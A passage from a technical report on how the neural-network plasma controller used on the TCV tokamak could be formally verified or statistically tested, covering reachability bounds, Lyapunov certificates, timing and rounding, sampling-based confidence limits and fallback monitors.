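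z_{k+1} = 1.15 z_k − 0.25 z_k = 0.90 z_k.

The value 0.25 is only an illustration, and the real response builds up more gradually because a voltage takes time to change a coil's current. The equation still contains the main difficulty of a long proof about an unstable plant.

In this example, a displacement of up to 1 mm in either direction shrinks to 0.12 mm after 20 steps, or 2 ms. If a tool stores the displacement and the controller's response as separate ranges, it loses the link between them. It then adds their widths, even though the two effects partly cancel, so the computed range grows by a factor of 1.15 + 0.25 = 1.40 per step. After 20 steps the range reaches about 84 cm in each direction, in a vessel 1.5 m high.

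A tool that keeps the link between displacement and response avoids this, but it adds relaxation error. If that error is a fraction ε of the set's width, each step multiplies the width by 0.90 + ε, so the set keeps shrinking only if ε is below 0.10. Since the response is 0.25 of the displacement, the error must stay below 40% of the response. On TCV, the combined errors for all 19 coils have to stay within that limit, and sensor noise also widens the set.

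In the main demonstration, the instability grows at a rate of 150 per second, or by a factor of 1.015 per step. A slower instability needs less feedback, so the table below includes a gentle controller as well as one that responds as strongly as before.

| | 1,400 per second | 150 per second, gentle response | 150 per second, strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response subtracts | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
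| True factor per step | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.765 |
| Factor if the link is lost | 1.40 | 1.04 | 1.265 |
| True width after 20 steps | 12% of start | 82% of start | 0.5% of start |
| Computed width after 20 steps, link lost | 840 times start | 2.2 times start | 110 times start |
| Relaxation error allowed per step | 10% of width | 1% of width | 23.5% of width |

Losing the link makes the proof fail in every column, although the failure takes longer to appear with the gentle controller. After 200 steps with that controller, the computed width is about 2,600 times the starting width, while the true width has fallen to 13% of it. The 1% allowance is also less strict than it looks. The gentle response is ten times smaller, so the allowance again permits an error of 40% of the response's size. For the strong response, it permits an error of 94%. A slower instability therefore does not make the network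 harder to bound, and a firm controller makes the proof easier as long as its response stays close to linear.

Delay changes the picture. If the controller acts on a displacement that is one step old, the loop becomes

z_{k+1} = 1.15 z_k − 0.25 z_{k−1}.

The true displacement still shrinks, eventually by a factor of about 0.86 per step, but the state now consists of two numbers, the present displacement and the previous one. A tool that stores them as separate ranges gets a set that grows by about 34% per step, even if it bounds the network perfectly. To avoid this growth, the tool has to preserve relations between different times as well as between the network and the plant. Zonotopes can do this because both displacements can share generators, but the relation weakens each time generators are merged.

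A longer delay can also make the claim itself false. With the same response of 0.25, this loop remains stable for delays of up to four steps, though with a four-step delay the oscillations shrink by only 2% per step. With a delay of five steps, or half a millisecond, they grow by 1.7% per step. So the verifier needs an upper limit on the delay that holds on the real machine, not just a typical value.

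### The program that ran on TCV

So far, this report has treated the network as a formula that produces its answer on time. TCV ran a compiled program, so a proof about that program must also cover its timing and arithmetic.

Degrave and colleagues used tfcompile, a compiler for networks written in Google's TensorFlow software, to turn the policy network and its table of targets into machine code. According to Felici, the team fitted the compiled network into TCV's control system by wrapping it as a block in Simulink, a graphical programming environment, and generating real-time code from the whole diagram. That code runs under MARTe2, a framework for real-time control software, and the network uses one processor thread.

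Each of these translations could introduce a mistake that a proof about the original network would miss. For later experiments, Tracey and colleagues defined the network in a different framework, JAX, and exported it as a shared library. A verifier could avoid analysing the compilers by extracting the weights and operations from the finished program and checking that they match the network in the proof.

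The network needs about 260,000 multiplications per evaluation. A 3 GHz processor core doing one multiplication and addition per clock tick would take 87 microseconds, which is too long. The team therefore designed the network for vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and made it small enough to run from the processor's fast L2 cache. At four bytes per number, the weights take about 1 MB.

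Degrave and colleagues describe the compiled code as "guaranteed to run within this time window". Their evidence is an extensive automated benchmark that every compiled policy had to pass before deployment, which covers only the runs it measured. The counterpart of a formal proof here would be worst-case execution time analysis, which computes an upper limit on running time from the program and a model of the processor. The network suits this analysis because it does nearly the same operations for every input. Most of the variation in running time would come from the computer, for example if another task displaced some of the weights from the cache.

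Any limit on the controller's running time would apply to one particular computer. *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* (Galperti, Felici and colleagues, 2024) describes a major upgrade of TCV's control system, with new signal hardware and two real-time computers that can operate in parallel. A change like this would require a new timing analysis, even if the network stayed the same.

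A closed-loop proof could also allow for some late commands. If the computer misses a deadline in the example without delay, the old voltage stays in force for another cycle. The displacement after two steps is then 0.785 of its starting value, compared with 0.81 if both commands arrive on time, so one missed update does no harm there. But if the same command stays in force for ten cycles, it pushes the plasma past the centre and slightly further out on the other side than where it started. The verifier could let every command be up to one cycle late and include that possibility among the disturbances. The claim would then depend on commands arriving within two cycles, which is easier to guarantee than one.

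The network in a proof uses exact real numbers, but the program rounds after almost every operation. Single precision, TensorFlow's default, keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and vector instructions change that order. Degrave and colleagues knew about the general problem and required the network to be accurate enough on TCV's processor.

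Rounding can in principle make a proof wrong. If one layer of a network adds 100 million to a signal and the next layer subtracts it, the signal passes through unchanged in real-number arithmetic, but single precision rounds it to a multiple of eight. A verifier could correctly prove a property of the real-number network that the running program violates.

Ordinary trained networks are much less fragile, and standard error analysis gives a limit that holds for any order of addition. When a program adds up n products wᵢxᵢ in single precision, the error is at most about

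n × 2⁻²⁴ × Σ |wᵢxᵢ|.

Rounding error in a hidden unit, which sums 256 products, is at most 0.0015% of the sum of the products' absolute values. With random weights of the usual initial size, this worst-case error grows about 13-fold per layer and could reach a few hundredths by the third ELU layer, where typical values are around 1. The actual error would almost always be far smaller, because rounding errors mostly cancel.

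LayerNorm needs more care because it subtracts the mean before dividing by the spread. If the mean were 1,000 times the spread, a rounding error of 0.0015% of the mean would become 1.5% of the spread. Whether the TCV network comes near that ratio depends on its weights and on how the team scaled the inputs, so a verifier would have to bound both the mean and the spread.

In the closed loop, rounding acts like a small, persistent disturbance. In the example with a factor of 0.90, an error of up to δ at every step keeps the computed set from shrinking below 10δ in each direction. Sensor noise probably imposes a much larger minimum, so rounding is unlikely to decide whether a TCV proof succeeds.

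The verifier's own arithmetic needs the same care, because ordinary rounding can make its bounds slightly too tight. Interval arithmetic prevents this. Sasaki and colleagues describe JuliaReach's analysis of the plant as a sound algorithm based on interval arithmetic. For TCV, the network half of the calculation would need equally careful rounding at all 10,000 steps.

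## Proving stability without following every step

A proof that follows the loop step by step has to bound the policy network 10,000 times for every second of plasma, and each bound can add error to the next. With a certificate, which is a function of the plant state, the verifier only has to prove that one control step moves the function's value in the right direction from every state in a region. If no step can leave the region, the same result applies at every later step.

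### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V acts like an energy that the closed loop keeps losing. If g(x) is the state one control step after x, and x* is the equilibrium, V has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1, at every state where V is below a chosen level ρ. A plasma that starts below ρ then stays below it, and after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value.

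The size of the error is often a bad choice for V. Take the vertical displacement from the last section, with a controller that acts one step late:

z_{k+1} = 1.15 z_k − 0.25 z_{k−1}.

This loop is stable. But if the plasma was centred one step ago and is 1 mm off now, it will be 1.15 mm off at the next step, so z² rises. A function that works is

V = (z_k − 0.29 z_{k−1})² + (z_k − 0.86 z_{k−1})².

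In the same step, the function falls from 2 to 0.82. It shrinks by at least about 26% at every step, whatever the two displacements are. Finding such a function is harder for a large nonlinear system, and no general method exists.

A barrier function proves less but is closer to the safety claim for TCV. It is a function h that is positive inside a set of safe states and zero on its edge. If f(x) is the rate of change of the state, the condition in continuous time is

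∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −α h(x), for some α > 0.

The state may approach the edge, but its permitted speed toward the edge shrinks to zero there, so it can't cross. The plasma doesn't have to converge to anything. The limits that ended training episodes usually can't serve as h directly, because a coil current can be just under its limit while the voltage is still driving it up. The verifier has to find a smaller set inside those limits that the state never leaves.

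Certificates can also allow for sensor noise. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives a version in which V loses a fraction κ of its value at each step, but a disturbance may add up to ν. If V starts below ρ, it never exceeds ρ as long as ν/κ is at most ρ. For example, if V loses 10% per step and noise adds at most 1, a V that starts below 10 never exceeds 10.

Textbook certificates cover all future time, but no TCV discharge can last forever. Induction drives the plasma current only while the ohmic currents keep changing, and those currents have limits. A TCV certificate would therefore have to change with time, so that V_{k+1}(g_k(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V_k(x) at step k. One check could still cover a whole straight stretch of the target table, as with bounds on the network.

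### How alpha-beta-CROWN checks a certificate

The verifier α,β-CROWN treats the whole condition as one function. For TCV, the computation graph would start from the plant state, pass through the sensor map and the policy network to the 19 voltages, and then through a plasma model to the next state. It would evaluate V at both ends and output

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ) V(x).

The tool then has to prove that F is never positive. Bounding the joined graph keeps the link between the plasma's motion and the controller's response.

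One complication is that α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while the states with V below ρ usually form a rounded shape. Requiring F ≤ 0 throughout a surrounding box can fail even when the certificate is valid, because V may rise in the corners. The tool therefore checks that every x in the box satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) in the box.

The verifier first searches for a violation by following gradients. If it finds none, it uses branch-and-bound on the box. Yang and colleagues changed the cutting rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium, where F approaches zero and the bounds have to be tightest. They can also repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest one that passes.

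A tool that bounds each term of a function separately can fail to prove that the function is positive near the equilibrium. For example, x² + y² − xy is positive everywhere except at the origin, but if x and y each run from −1 to 1, the tool gets a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Shrinking the square reduces this error, but the function's values near the origin shrink just as fast, so a square that touches the origin fails at every size. Tools get around this by allowing a small tolerance (10⁻⁶ in the tutorial's example) or leaving out a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A quadratic V for a TCV model with 100 plasma and conductor states and three steps of delay would have 157 variables and up to 12,246 products like xy.

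Sample-and-hold control helps because the check can use a formula for one whole control step. A continuous-time check has to bound the product of V's slope and the plant's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. Shi and colleagues verified a discrete-time cart-pole in 2.7 seconds. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) needed 21 hours for a continuous-time cart-pole, though their certificate also covered a region more than 200 times larger. A discrete-time proof for TCV would still need a separate bound on the motion between commands.

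### The largest systems certified so far

| System | States | What the proof shows | Time | How the controller was trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor, discrete time (Shi and colleagues) | 6 | Converges to hover | 49 s | Together with the certificate |
| Cart-pole, continuous time (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Reaches a small set around the equilibrium | 21 hours | Together with the certificate |
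| Planar quadrotor, continuous time (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Never leaves a set | 58 hours | Together with the certificate |
| Two-joint robot arm, continuous time (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Converges | 53 minutes | Beforehand, with a different certificate |
| Epidemic model, continuous time (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | Converges | 77 s | No neural controller |

All of these systems, including the eight-dimensional output-feedback quadrotor, are much smaller than a 100-state plasma model, and most of the networks are small too. Shi and colleagues' controllers have only eight units in each hidden layer. For the six-state quadrotor, their certified region fills about 1% of the box they searched.

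In continuous time, Li and colleagues could not prove that their six-state quadrotor converges. They proved only that the Lyapunov function V decreases in a very thin band around one of its level sets, which is enough to keep the drone's state inside that level set. For a 12-state quadrotor, they sampled more than a million trajectories, and all converged. But longer gradient searches often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed, so they had no proof.

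The last two rows of the table come from a different tool. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network as V. The network divides the state space into regions, and V is linear within each one, so only the plant and controller are nonlinear there. The tool lists all the regions, 3,010 for the robot arm, and checks them in parallel. The arm's controller has four hidden layers of 64 tanh units, or about 13,000 parameters, a twentieth as many as TCV's. Two competing tools reached the one-hour time limit on the arm, and a third returned an error.

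Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so the computation time probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Many practical cases are much easier.

### A policy trained for reward alone

Training the controller together with the certificate helps because, if V rises at some state, the training program can change V, the controller's response there, or both. The TCV controller's weights are fixed, so the verifier can change only V. If it finds no certificate, the loop may be unstable, or the search may have missed a V that works.

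An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a controller can behave well in every test and still fail a formal check. They trained cart-pole controllers and certificates but left out the final stage, which corrects states where the Lyapunov condition fails. Every sampled trajectory converged in all the training runs, but none of the runs passed the formal check. All of them passed when the final stage was included, but TCV's policy never went through such a stage.

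The robot-arm proof in the table is closer to TCV's situation because the tool left the controller unchanged. But its developers had trained that controller using a contraction metric, a certificate that nearby trajectories converge towards each other, so it too was trained for more than performance.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, address the harder case, in which an authority has to certify a vendor's finished controller without changing it. Their method looks for an invariant set, a set of states that one control step maps into itself. α,β-CROWN can check whether a box is invariant, but the invariant sets of a nonlinear loop are rarely boxes. The researchers therefore train an invertible neural network to distort the state space until a box is invariant, verify that box, and map it back to the original space.

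In the delayed example, if z_k and z_{k−1} can each be anything up to 1 mm in either direction, the next displacement can reach 1.40 mm, which is outside that box. In the coordinates p = z_k − 0.29 z_{k−1} and q = z_k − 0.86 z_{k−1}, one step multiplies p by about 0.86 and q by about 0.29, so a box around zero shrinks with each step. A linear change of coordinates is enough here, but a nonlinear loop may need a nonlinear one.

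Song and colleagues found and proved invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a baseline adapted from a related method found none. This is the most encouraging result for verifying TCV's controller with its weights fixed. But their formulation gives the controller the exact plant state and has no disturbances, so a version for TCV would have to add the sensor map and noise.

### Could the critic be the certificate?

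The critic already rates how well things will go from here, so it is natural to ask whether it could serve as V. In some settings a function like this does work. Let ω(x) be a cost that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and add it up along the whole future trajectory:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ω(x(t)) dt.

V falls at exactly the rate ω along a trajectory, because the part already travelled no longer counts toward it. Li and colleagues build on this fact. The states that converge are those where V is finite.

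TCV's critic differs from this V because of the discount. Let c be the shortfall in reward at one step, meaning the maximum of 0.01 minus the reward earned. The discounted total J satisfies

J(x) = c(x) + 0.99 J(g(x)).

Rearranging this shows that J falls only when

c(x) > 0.01 J(x).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present and future shortfalls, with most of the weight on the next 100 steps, or 10 ms. J therefore falls only if the present shortfall is larger than this average. If the present score is perfect but a scheduled target change will lower it 5 ms from now, J rises by 1% at every step until then. Although nothing has gone wrong, this rise means that J fails as a Lyapunov function.

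The policy's small constant errors are also a problem. They leave a constant shortfall after the plasma settles, so J stops falling before it reaches zero. The discount also hides slow failures. An undiscounted total would be infinite for a plasma that never settled, but J, apart from the termination penalty, can never exceed 1, even if the score is zero forever.

This would all be true of a perfect critic, but the trained critic only approximates J (with the sign reversed and a constant added), and it evaluates the randomised policy that explored during training rather than the fixed one that ran on TCV. If J shrank over about 10 ms, it would fall by only about 1% per step, and an approximation error that changed by 1% from one step to the next could hide the fall.

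The critic also depends on past measurements through its LSTM, so it can rate the same plasma state differently depending on what came before. Treating the LSTM's 512 memory values as extra states would give the certificate several times as many states as the plant. Degrave and colleagues trained the critic on sequences of 64 steps, or 6.4 ms, so they had no particular reason to expect consistent ratings over a whole discharge.

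A better use of the same idea would be to keep the actor fixed and train a new V on undiscounted costs. Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch of each trajectory and add the current estimate of V at the end of it. In their tests, stretches as short as 0.01 s were useful. That is 100 control steps on TCV, which FGE would take about 200 seconds to simulate at the speed Tracey and colleagues reported. A linear plasma model would therefore be more practical for most of the training. The verifier could return the states where V fails, and the training program could correct V there, as *Hyperlyve* does.

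### Linearising the network at an operating point

Near one operating point, an engineer can avoid the search for V by replacing the network with its derivative. This is a matrix K with 19 rows and 92 columns, whose entries say how much each voltage changes per unit change in each measurement. By the chain rule,

K = W₅ D₄ W₄ D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ L W₁.

W₁ contains the first layer's weights for the 92 measurements, and the other W matrices contain the later layers' weights. L is the derivative of LayerNorm, D₁ contains the slopes of the tanh units, and D₂ to D₄ contain the slopes of the ELU units. Ordinary machine-learning software can compute K in well under a second.

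The plasma side uses the linear model from FGE, with matrices A and B for the plant and C for the measurements. Holding each voltage for Δ = 0.1 ms gives an exact one-step formula, with

A_d = e^(AΔ) and B_d = (∫₀^Δ e^(As) ds) B.

The closed loop is then

δx_{k+1} = (A_d + B_d K C) δx_k.

Delays add past commands to the state, as before. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has a magnitude below 1. At elongation 1.9, the uncontrolled plasma has an eigenvalue of about 1.15, and K has to bring its magnitude below 1 without pushing any other eigenvalue's magnitude above 1. A laptop can do this calculation in about a second, even with 333 states. The existing growth-rate calculation already does half of it, but leaves out the controller.

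Because of the steady errors, the plasma settles near the target rather than on it, so the engineer has to find the closed loop's operating point. Even there, the ohmic currents keep drifting, and K drifts with them. Some eigenvalues may also be very close to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.9999 counts as stable, but the disturbance would take one second to shrink to 37% of its original size.

Eigenvalues alone also don't show how close the loop is to instability. Robustness margins do, by measuring how much the controller's response can change before control fails. In the simple example without delay, the controller subtracts 0.25 of the displacement, and any value between 0.15 and 2.15 would work. With a one-step delay, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 1, so the response can weaken by up to 40% or grow up to fourfold before control fails. Stabilizing an unstable plasma always requires some minimum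 response.

With 19 voltages, testing one coil at a time can be misleading, since small errors in several coils may combine. A stricter margin allows any linear error Δ_u in the 19 commands together. If T(ω) is the closed loop's response, at frequency ω, from an added command to the command the network returns, the loop remains stable for every error whose size is below

1 / max over ω of σ_max(T(ω)),

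where σ_max is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This guarantee is often pessimistic, but it covers all combinations.

Degrave and colleagues note that engineers also design conventional PID loops on linear models, with gains that change as the targets move. Stability margins for the learned policy would therefore be a familiar kind of evidence, but K has 1,748 entries instead of a few gains, and all of them can change with the operating point.

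### What a stable linear model leaves out

If the eigenvalues pass, the linear model is provably stable around that operating point. If FGE's equations are also smooth there, sufficiently small disturbances will die away in the nonlinear model too. But the eigenvalues don't show how large a disturbance can be before this stops being true. A 1 cm displacement, or a kick that pushes the plasma onto the wall, may be too large.

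Moving targets aren't covered either, even if the loop passes at every moment. Take the matrices

M₁ = [0.5 2; 0 0.5] and M₂ = [0.5 0; 2 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both have eigenvalues of 0.5, so either one alone shrinks every disturbance in the end. Alternating between them multiplies some disturbances by about 4.5 every two steps. Slow changes are much safer than this, and TCV's targets usually move slowly compared with the control step. A proof would still have to show that they move slowly enough.

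The linear result can be the starting point for a regional one. Writing M for the closed-loop matrix and choosing any positive definite matrix Q, an engineer can solve

Mᵀ P M − P = −Q

for P. The function V = δxᵀ P δx is then a Lyapunov function for the linear loop, and a verifier can test how far it still works with the real network. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines a local and a regional check for an iron ball that a controller holds at a set height. Close to the equilibrium, the continuous-time eigenvalues all had real parts of −7.48 or below, which proves local stability. A solver called dReal then proved the Lyapunov conditions over a wider region. That system has only three states, so the wider check was far easier than it would be for TCV.

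### Quadratic constraints for 1,024 units

A family of methods based on quadratic constraints avoids both cutting the state space and bounding thousands of products separately. Suppose that, within some region, the slope of hidden unit i stays between aᵢ and bᵢ. If vᵢ and wᵢ are the changes in its input and output from the operating point, then

(wᵢ − aᵢvᵢ)(bᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

A solver looks for a quadratic V and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

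V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢvᵢ)(bᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

whenever x and the wᵢ are not all zero. Here x is the deviation of the plant state and x⁺ is its value one step later. The sum is never negative inside the region, so V has to fall there. With a linear plant, the whole expression is one quadratic form, and the solver can test all its products at once through a single matrix inequality. This is a semidefinite programme, a standard type of optimisation problem.

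For a 157-state model and the actor's 1,024 hidden units, the matrix would have 1,181 rows, and the solver would have to choose 12,403 entries of P and 1,024 multipliers. A standard solver that stores one number for every pair of unknowns would need about 1.4 GB, or about 26 GB with the 333-state model. These rough counts for one linear model suggest that the calculation would be heavy but not impossible. However, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* says that semidefinite methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

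The slope limits could be a bigger obstacle than the matrix. Over all possible inputs, the slope of an ELU or tanh unit ranges from almost 0 to 1. If the constraints allow slopes of 0 everywhere, they also allow a network that doesn't respond to its inputs. An elongated plasma is unstable without feedback, so no certificate can exist in that case. The method can therefore work only in a region where the slopes stay close to their values at the operating point.

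An ELU whose input stays between −0.1 and 0.1 has a slope between 0.905 and 1. If every slope in the actor's four hidden layers fell by 10%, the network's response would weaken by about 34%, just within the 40% reduction that the simple vertical example tolerates. But the constraints let each slope vary independently, so contributions that cancel in the real network may no longer cancel, and the worst-case change in the response can be much larger. LayerNorm needs its own constraint, though in a small enough region the verifier could again treat it as a fixed linear map with a bounded error. The trained weights will determine whether that region is large enough to contain the plasma's normal movements and the effects of sensor noise.

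## Evidence that falls short of proof

Certificates and reachable sets both require bounds on every part of the loop, and some of those bounds may be unobtainable. Even without them, an engineer can treat the policy network and FGE as one black box, simulate them together many times and count how often the plasma leaves the safe set. This gives an upper limit on the probability of failure in the simulator, but does not prove that failure is impossible there.

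### Counting clean runs

Let p be the probability that a random run fails. If each run has new plasma parameters, voltage offsets and sensor noise, as in training, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that would still produce N clean runs 5% of the time. After N clean runs, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

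If N independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per run is about 3/N for large N. A limit of one failure in a thousand runs therefore takes 2,995 clean runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence in the one-in-a-thousand limit to 99.9% takes far fewer runs than lowering the limit to one in a million, with a total of 6,905.

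The formula doesn't depend on the number of currents, sensors or control steps. LayerNorm and the moving plasma boundary don't affect it either, as long as the simulator can run. Gaussian noise needs no cut-off. Because the noise doesn't take its worst value at every step, a controller that fails the worst-case claim could still pass this test easily.

The engineer has to choose N in advance and keep the weights fixed. If a run fails and the team retrains the policy, the count restarts from zero. A plan can also allow for failures; with one failure, about 4,740 runs support the same one-in-a-thousand limit. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) similarly allows some failed samples and gives a weaker guarantee, because methods that allow none can produce very small safe sets when there are a few outliers.

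Published tests of learned tokamak controllers are much smaller. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy to control the stored energy and edge safety factor of a simulated ITER-sized plasma. They ran it once on each of 100 sampled targets, and no run ended early, which supports an upper limit of 3% on the rate of early termination. Tests on real plasmas are smaller still. Xing and colleagues reported about ten discharges on EXL-50U. Ten discharges with no early termination would support an upper limit of 26%, and only if the conditions had varied at random.

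### What the runs cost

In 2022, Felici said that simulating a few seconds of plasma takes hours. Tracey and colleagues give a higher figure of more than five hours for each second of plasma. Even at that speed, the 5,000 simulators used in training could have finished 2,995 one-second runs in a single batch in under six hours. Three million runs would have taken them about 139 days.

The training runs can't count towards the total, because the policy was still changing and its actions were partly random. Degrave and colleagues monitored the deterministic version of the policy during training, but they don't report a failure count for the final weights.

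FGE is much faster now. Heiß and colleagues simulated 1.7 seconds of a TCV discharge in 225.9 seconds on one desktop processor, or about 13 ms of computing per time step. Each step covered 0.1 ms of the discharge, five times as long as the steps used in training. If a shorter step takes as long to compute, simulating one second of plasma at the training step length would take about 11 minutes.

| Limit on failure probability | Clean runs | 5,000 simulators, training-era speed | 5,000 simulators, current speed |
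|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 hours | 11 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 139 days | 4.6 days |

A single desktop computer would need about 23 days for the one-in-a-thousand limit. In a test on the fictitious Anamak tokamak, the linearised model took 0.9 ms per step, compared with 10.5 ms for the full model, but its runs provide little evidence about a plasma that moves far from its reference equilibrium. The Swiss Plasma Center has made FGE's source code public, so outsiders could run the full test on a retrained policy.

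### The distribution behind the number

The limit on p applies only to the distribution that the engineer sampled. Suppose the controller fails only when resistance, pressure and central safety factor are all in the top 5% of their ranges (on the logarithmic scale used in training). One random run in 8,000 meets that condition, so there is a 69% chance that none of 2,995 runs will. The one-in-a-thousand claim would still be true, but the controller would fail every time on a real plasma with those values. Tracey and colleagues suspected that one of their TCV plasmas was near the edge of the resistivity range.

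The starting state needs a distribution too, because clean runs from the single equilibrium used in training say nothing about a slightly different handover.

More runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. If FGE leaves out sticking power supplies, even three million clean runs would not show how the policy handles them. As one useful check, Choi and colleagues ran their policy, without retraining, on two altered plants with different heat-transport models, density profiles and beam absorption, and they report that control remained robust. For TCV, an engineer could similarly vary the vessel model and the power-supply model. A policy that failed after a small change would be a poor candidate for the machine, even if it had scored well in the original simulator.

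### Tubes with a confidence level

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close the successful runs came to failing. Statistical reachability methods estimate the whole region that the trajectories occupy. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) starts with a ball of initial states and simulates trajectories from its centre and from random points on its surface. Sampling the surface is enough for a smooth plant without random noise, because every state on the edge of the later set started on the surface of the ball.

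At each time, GoTube finds the largest distance m between a sampled trajectory and the central one. It multiplies m by a safety factor μ, such as 1.1, to get the tube's radius. It then estimates how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. From this it works out a patch of the surface around each sample from which trajectories should stay inside the tube. It adds samples until the patches cover enough of the surface for the desired confidence level.

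Errors don't build up from step to step, because each radius comes from simulated trajectories and not from the previous radius. In one test, a recurrent network balanced a pole on a cart for 10 seconds. GoTube produced a narrow tube for the full period, while the bounds from all four conventional tools diverged.

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists GoTube 2.0's results in the 2024 closed-loop competition at 90% confidence. GoTube passed the quadrotor task in 7.9 seconds, compared with 215 seconds for CORA and 3,465 for CROWN-Reach. It also passed CartPole in 40 seconds for the full starting set, which the sound tools have not done. On spacecraft docking it succeeded only after its developers halved the radius of the starting set. For several tasks it computed the tube only at listed times and left the motion between them unchecked. It was not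 among the four tools in the 2026 competition.

GoTube would be a poor fit for TCV. Gruenbacher and colleagues say the method does not yet suit plants with random dynamics, which rules out fresh sensor noise at every step. The number of samples it needs also grows quickly with dimension. On an ordinary sphere, a patch reaching 30 degrees from its centre covers about 7% of the surface. In 100 dimensions, the size of the smaller plasma model, a patch with the same angle covers less than 10⁻³⁰ of the surface. Counting clean runs avoids this problem because it only bounds how often failures occur, whereas GoTube tries to bound the worst trajectory from any starting state in the ball.

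Conformal prediction, which uses errors on past samples to bound the error on a new one, works better here. Each simulated discharge gets one score, such as its largest boundary error at any moment, and q is the highest score in 2,995 runs. With 95% confidence, a new run from the same distribution then has at least a 99.9% chance of staying at or below q throughout. If q were 1.7 cm, this bound would leave a margin of 0.3 cm below the 2 cm tolerance.

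Using a single score per run matters because a 99.9% guarantee for each control step separately would allow ten bad steps in every second, so every discharge could fail. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds whole trajectories because prediction errors at different steps can be correlated in any way. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), a trajectory whose score is below the threshold lies inside the computed sets at every step, so the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the time horizon. The guarantee covers only the policy that produced the data, so a retrained controller needs new runs or an extra argument about how its trajectories differ.

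These methods could also supply the bound on the linear plasma model's error that a formal proof currently lacks. An engineer could estimate this bound from FGE runs with a conformal method, then use a sound verification tool to prove that the controller is safe for every error within it. The combined result would still be probabilistic, but only the model error would have to be sampled.

### Looking for a failure on purpose

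Falsification searches for the worst case, whereas random runs mostly test ordinary plasmas. For each run, the search program computes the smallest margin to the edge of the safe set, then adjusts the starting state, plasma parameters and disturbances to reduce that margin. If the margin becomes negative, the claim that every run stays safe is false for the model.

Competition tools already combine simulation with proof. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA runs random simulations before it attempts a proof. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. On TCV, an engineer should at least repeat a failed run with shorter time steps and a tighter solver tolerance, to check that numerical error did not cause the failure.

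A good starting guess can make the search for a violation very short. In the 2024 competition, JuliaReach started the "more robust" double pendulum from the highest allowed value of every state and found a violation within 18 control steps. The eight corners of TCV's parameter box would be obvious places to begin. One second of sensor noise contains 910,000 values, too many to search freely, but a constant offset for each of the 91 sensors adds only 91 values. FGE's exact derivatives could help guide the search.

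An unsuccessful search for failures doesn't give a probability of failure, because the program chose its runs deliberately and the formula for clean runs no longer applies. It is still some evidence of safety, since a long search by a good optimiser would probably have found any large, easily reached region of failure. But a controller whose failures are hard to find could produce the same result as a safe one. In 2024, CORA could neither find a violation by the standard navigation controller nor prove it safe, and CROWN-Reach then proved it safe by splitting the starting set into 640 pieces. For Lin and colleagues' rover, by contrast, random simulations missed many unsafe states.

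### Proving the fallback instead of the network

The protection layer that Degrave and colleagues recommend could be an interlock, which steps in when a limit is crossed, or a simpler fallback controller. With a fallback, a monitor checks the plasma at every control step and takes control away from the network if necessary. Let A be the set of states in which the monitor leaves the network in charge, R the set from which the fallback can recover, and d the number of steps before the fallback takes effect. The proof then has two parts:

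- From every state in A, whatever voltages the network commands, the plant is in R after d steps and has stayed in the safe set.
- From every state in R, the fallback keeps the plant in the safe set.

Neither part involves the network's weights. The proof still needs a plasma model, bounds on sensor noise and limits on the power supplies. The monitor works from measurements, so it has to act whenever the readings could come from a state outside A.

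Time is the main difficulty. At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, an uncontrolled displacement grows by a factor of e in 0.7 ms, or about seven control steps. A network that pushes the wrong way leaves even less time. In the simplest model, the displacement z obeys

dz/dt = g z + u, with |u| ≤ U,

where g is the growth rate and u is the push from the coils. Beyond z = U/g, the instability is stronger than the largest possible correction and no controller can recover. If the plasma starts perfectly centred and the network pushes as hard as it can in one direction, then

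z(t) = (U/g)(e^(gt) − 1),

which reaches the point of no return at t = ln 2 / g. This is just the doubling time of the instability, and stronger coils don't extend it because they strengthen the wrong push as much as the correction.

| Plasma | Time until recovery is impossible | Control steps |
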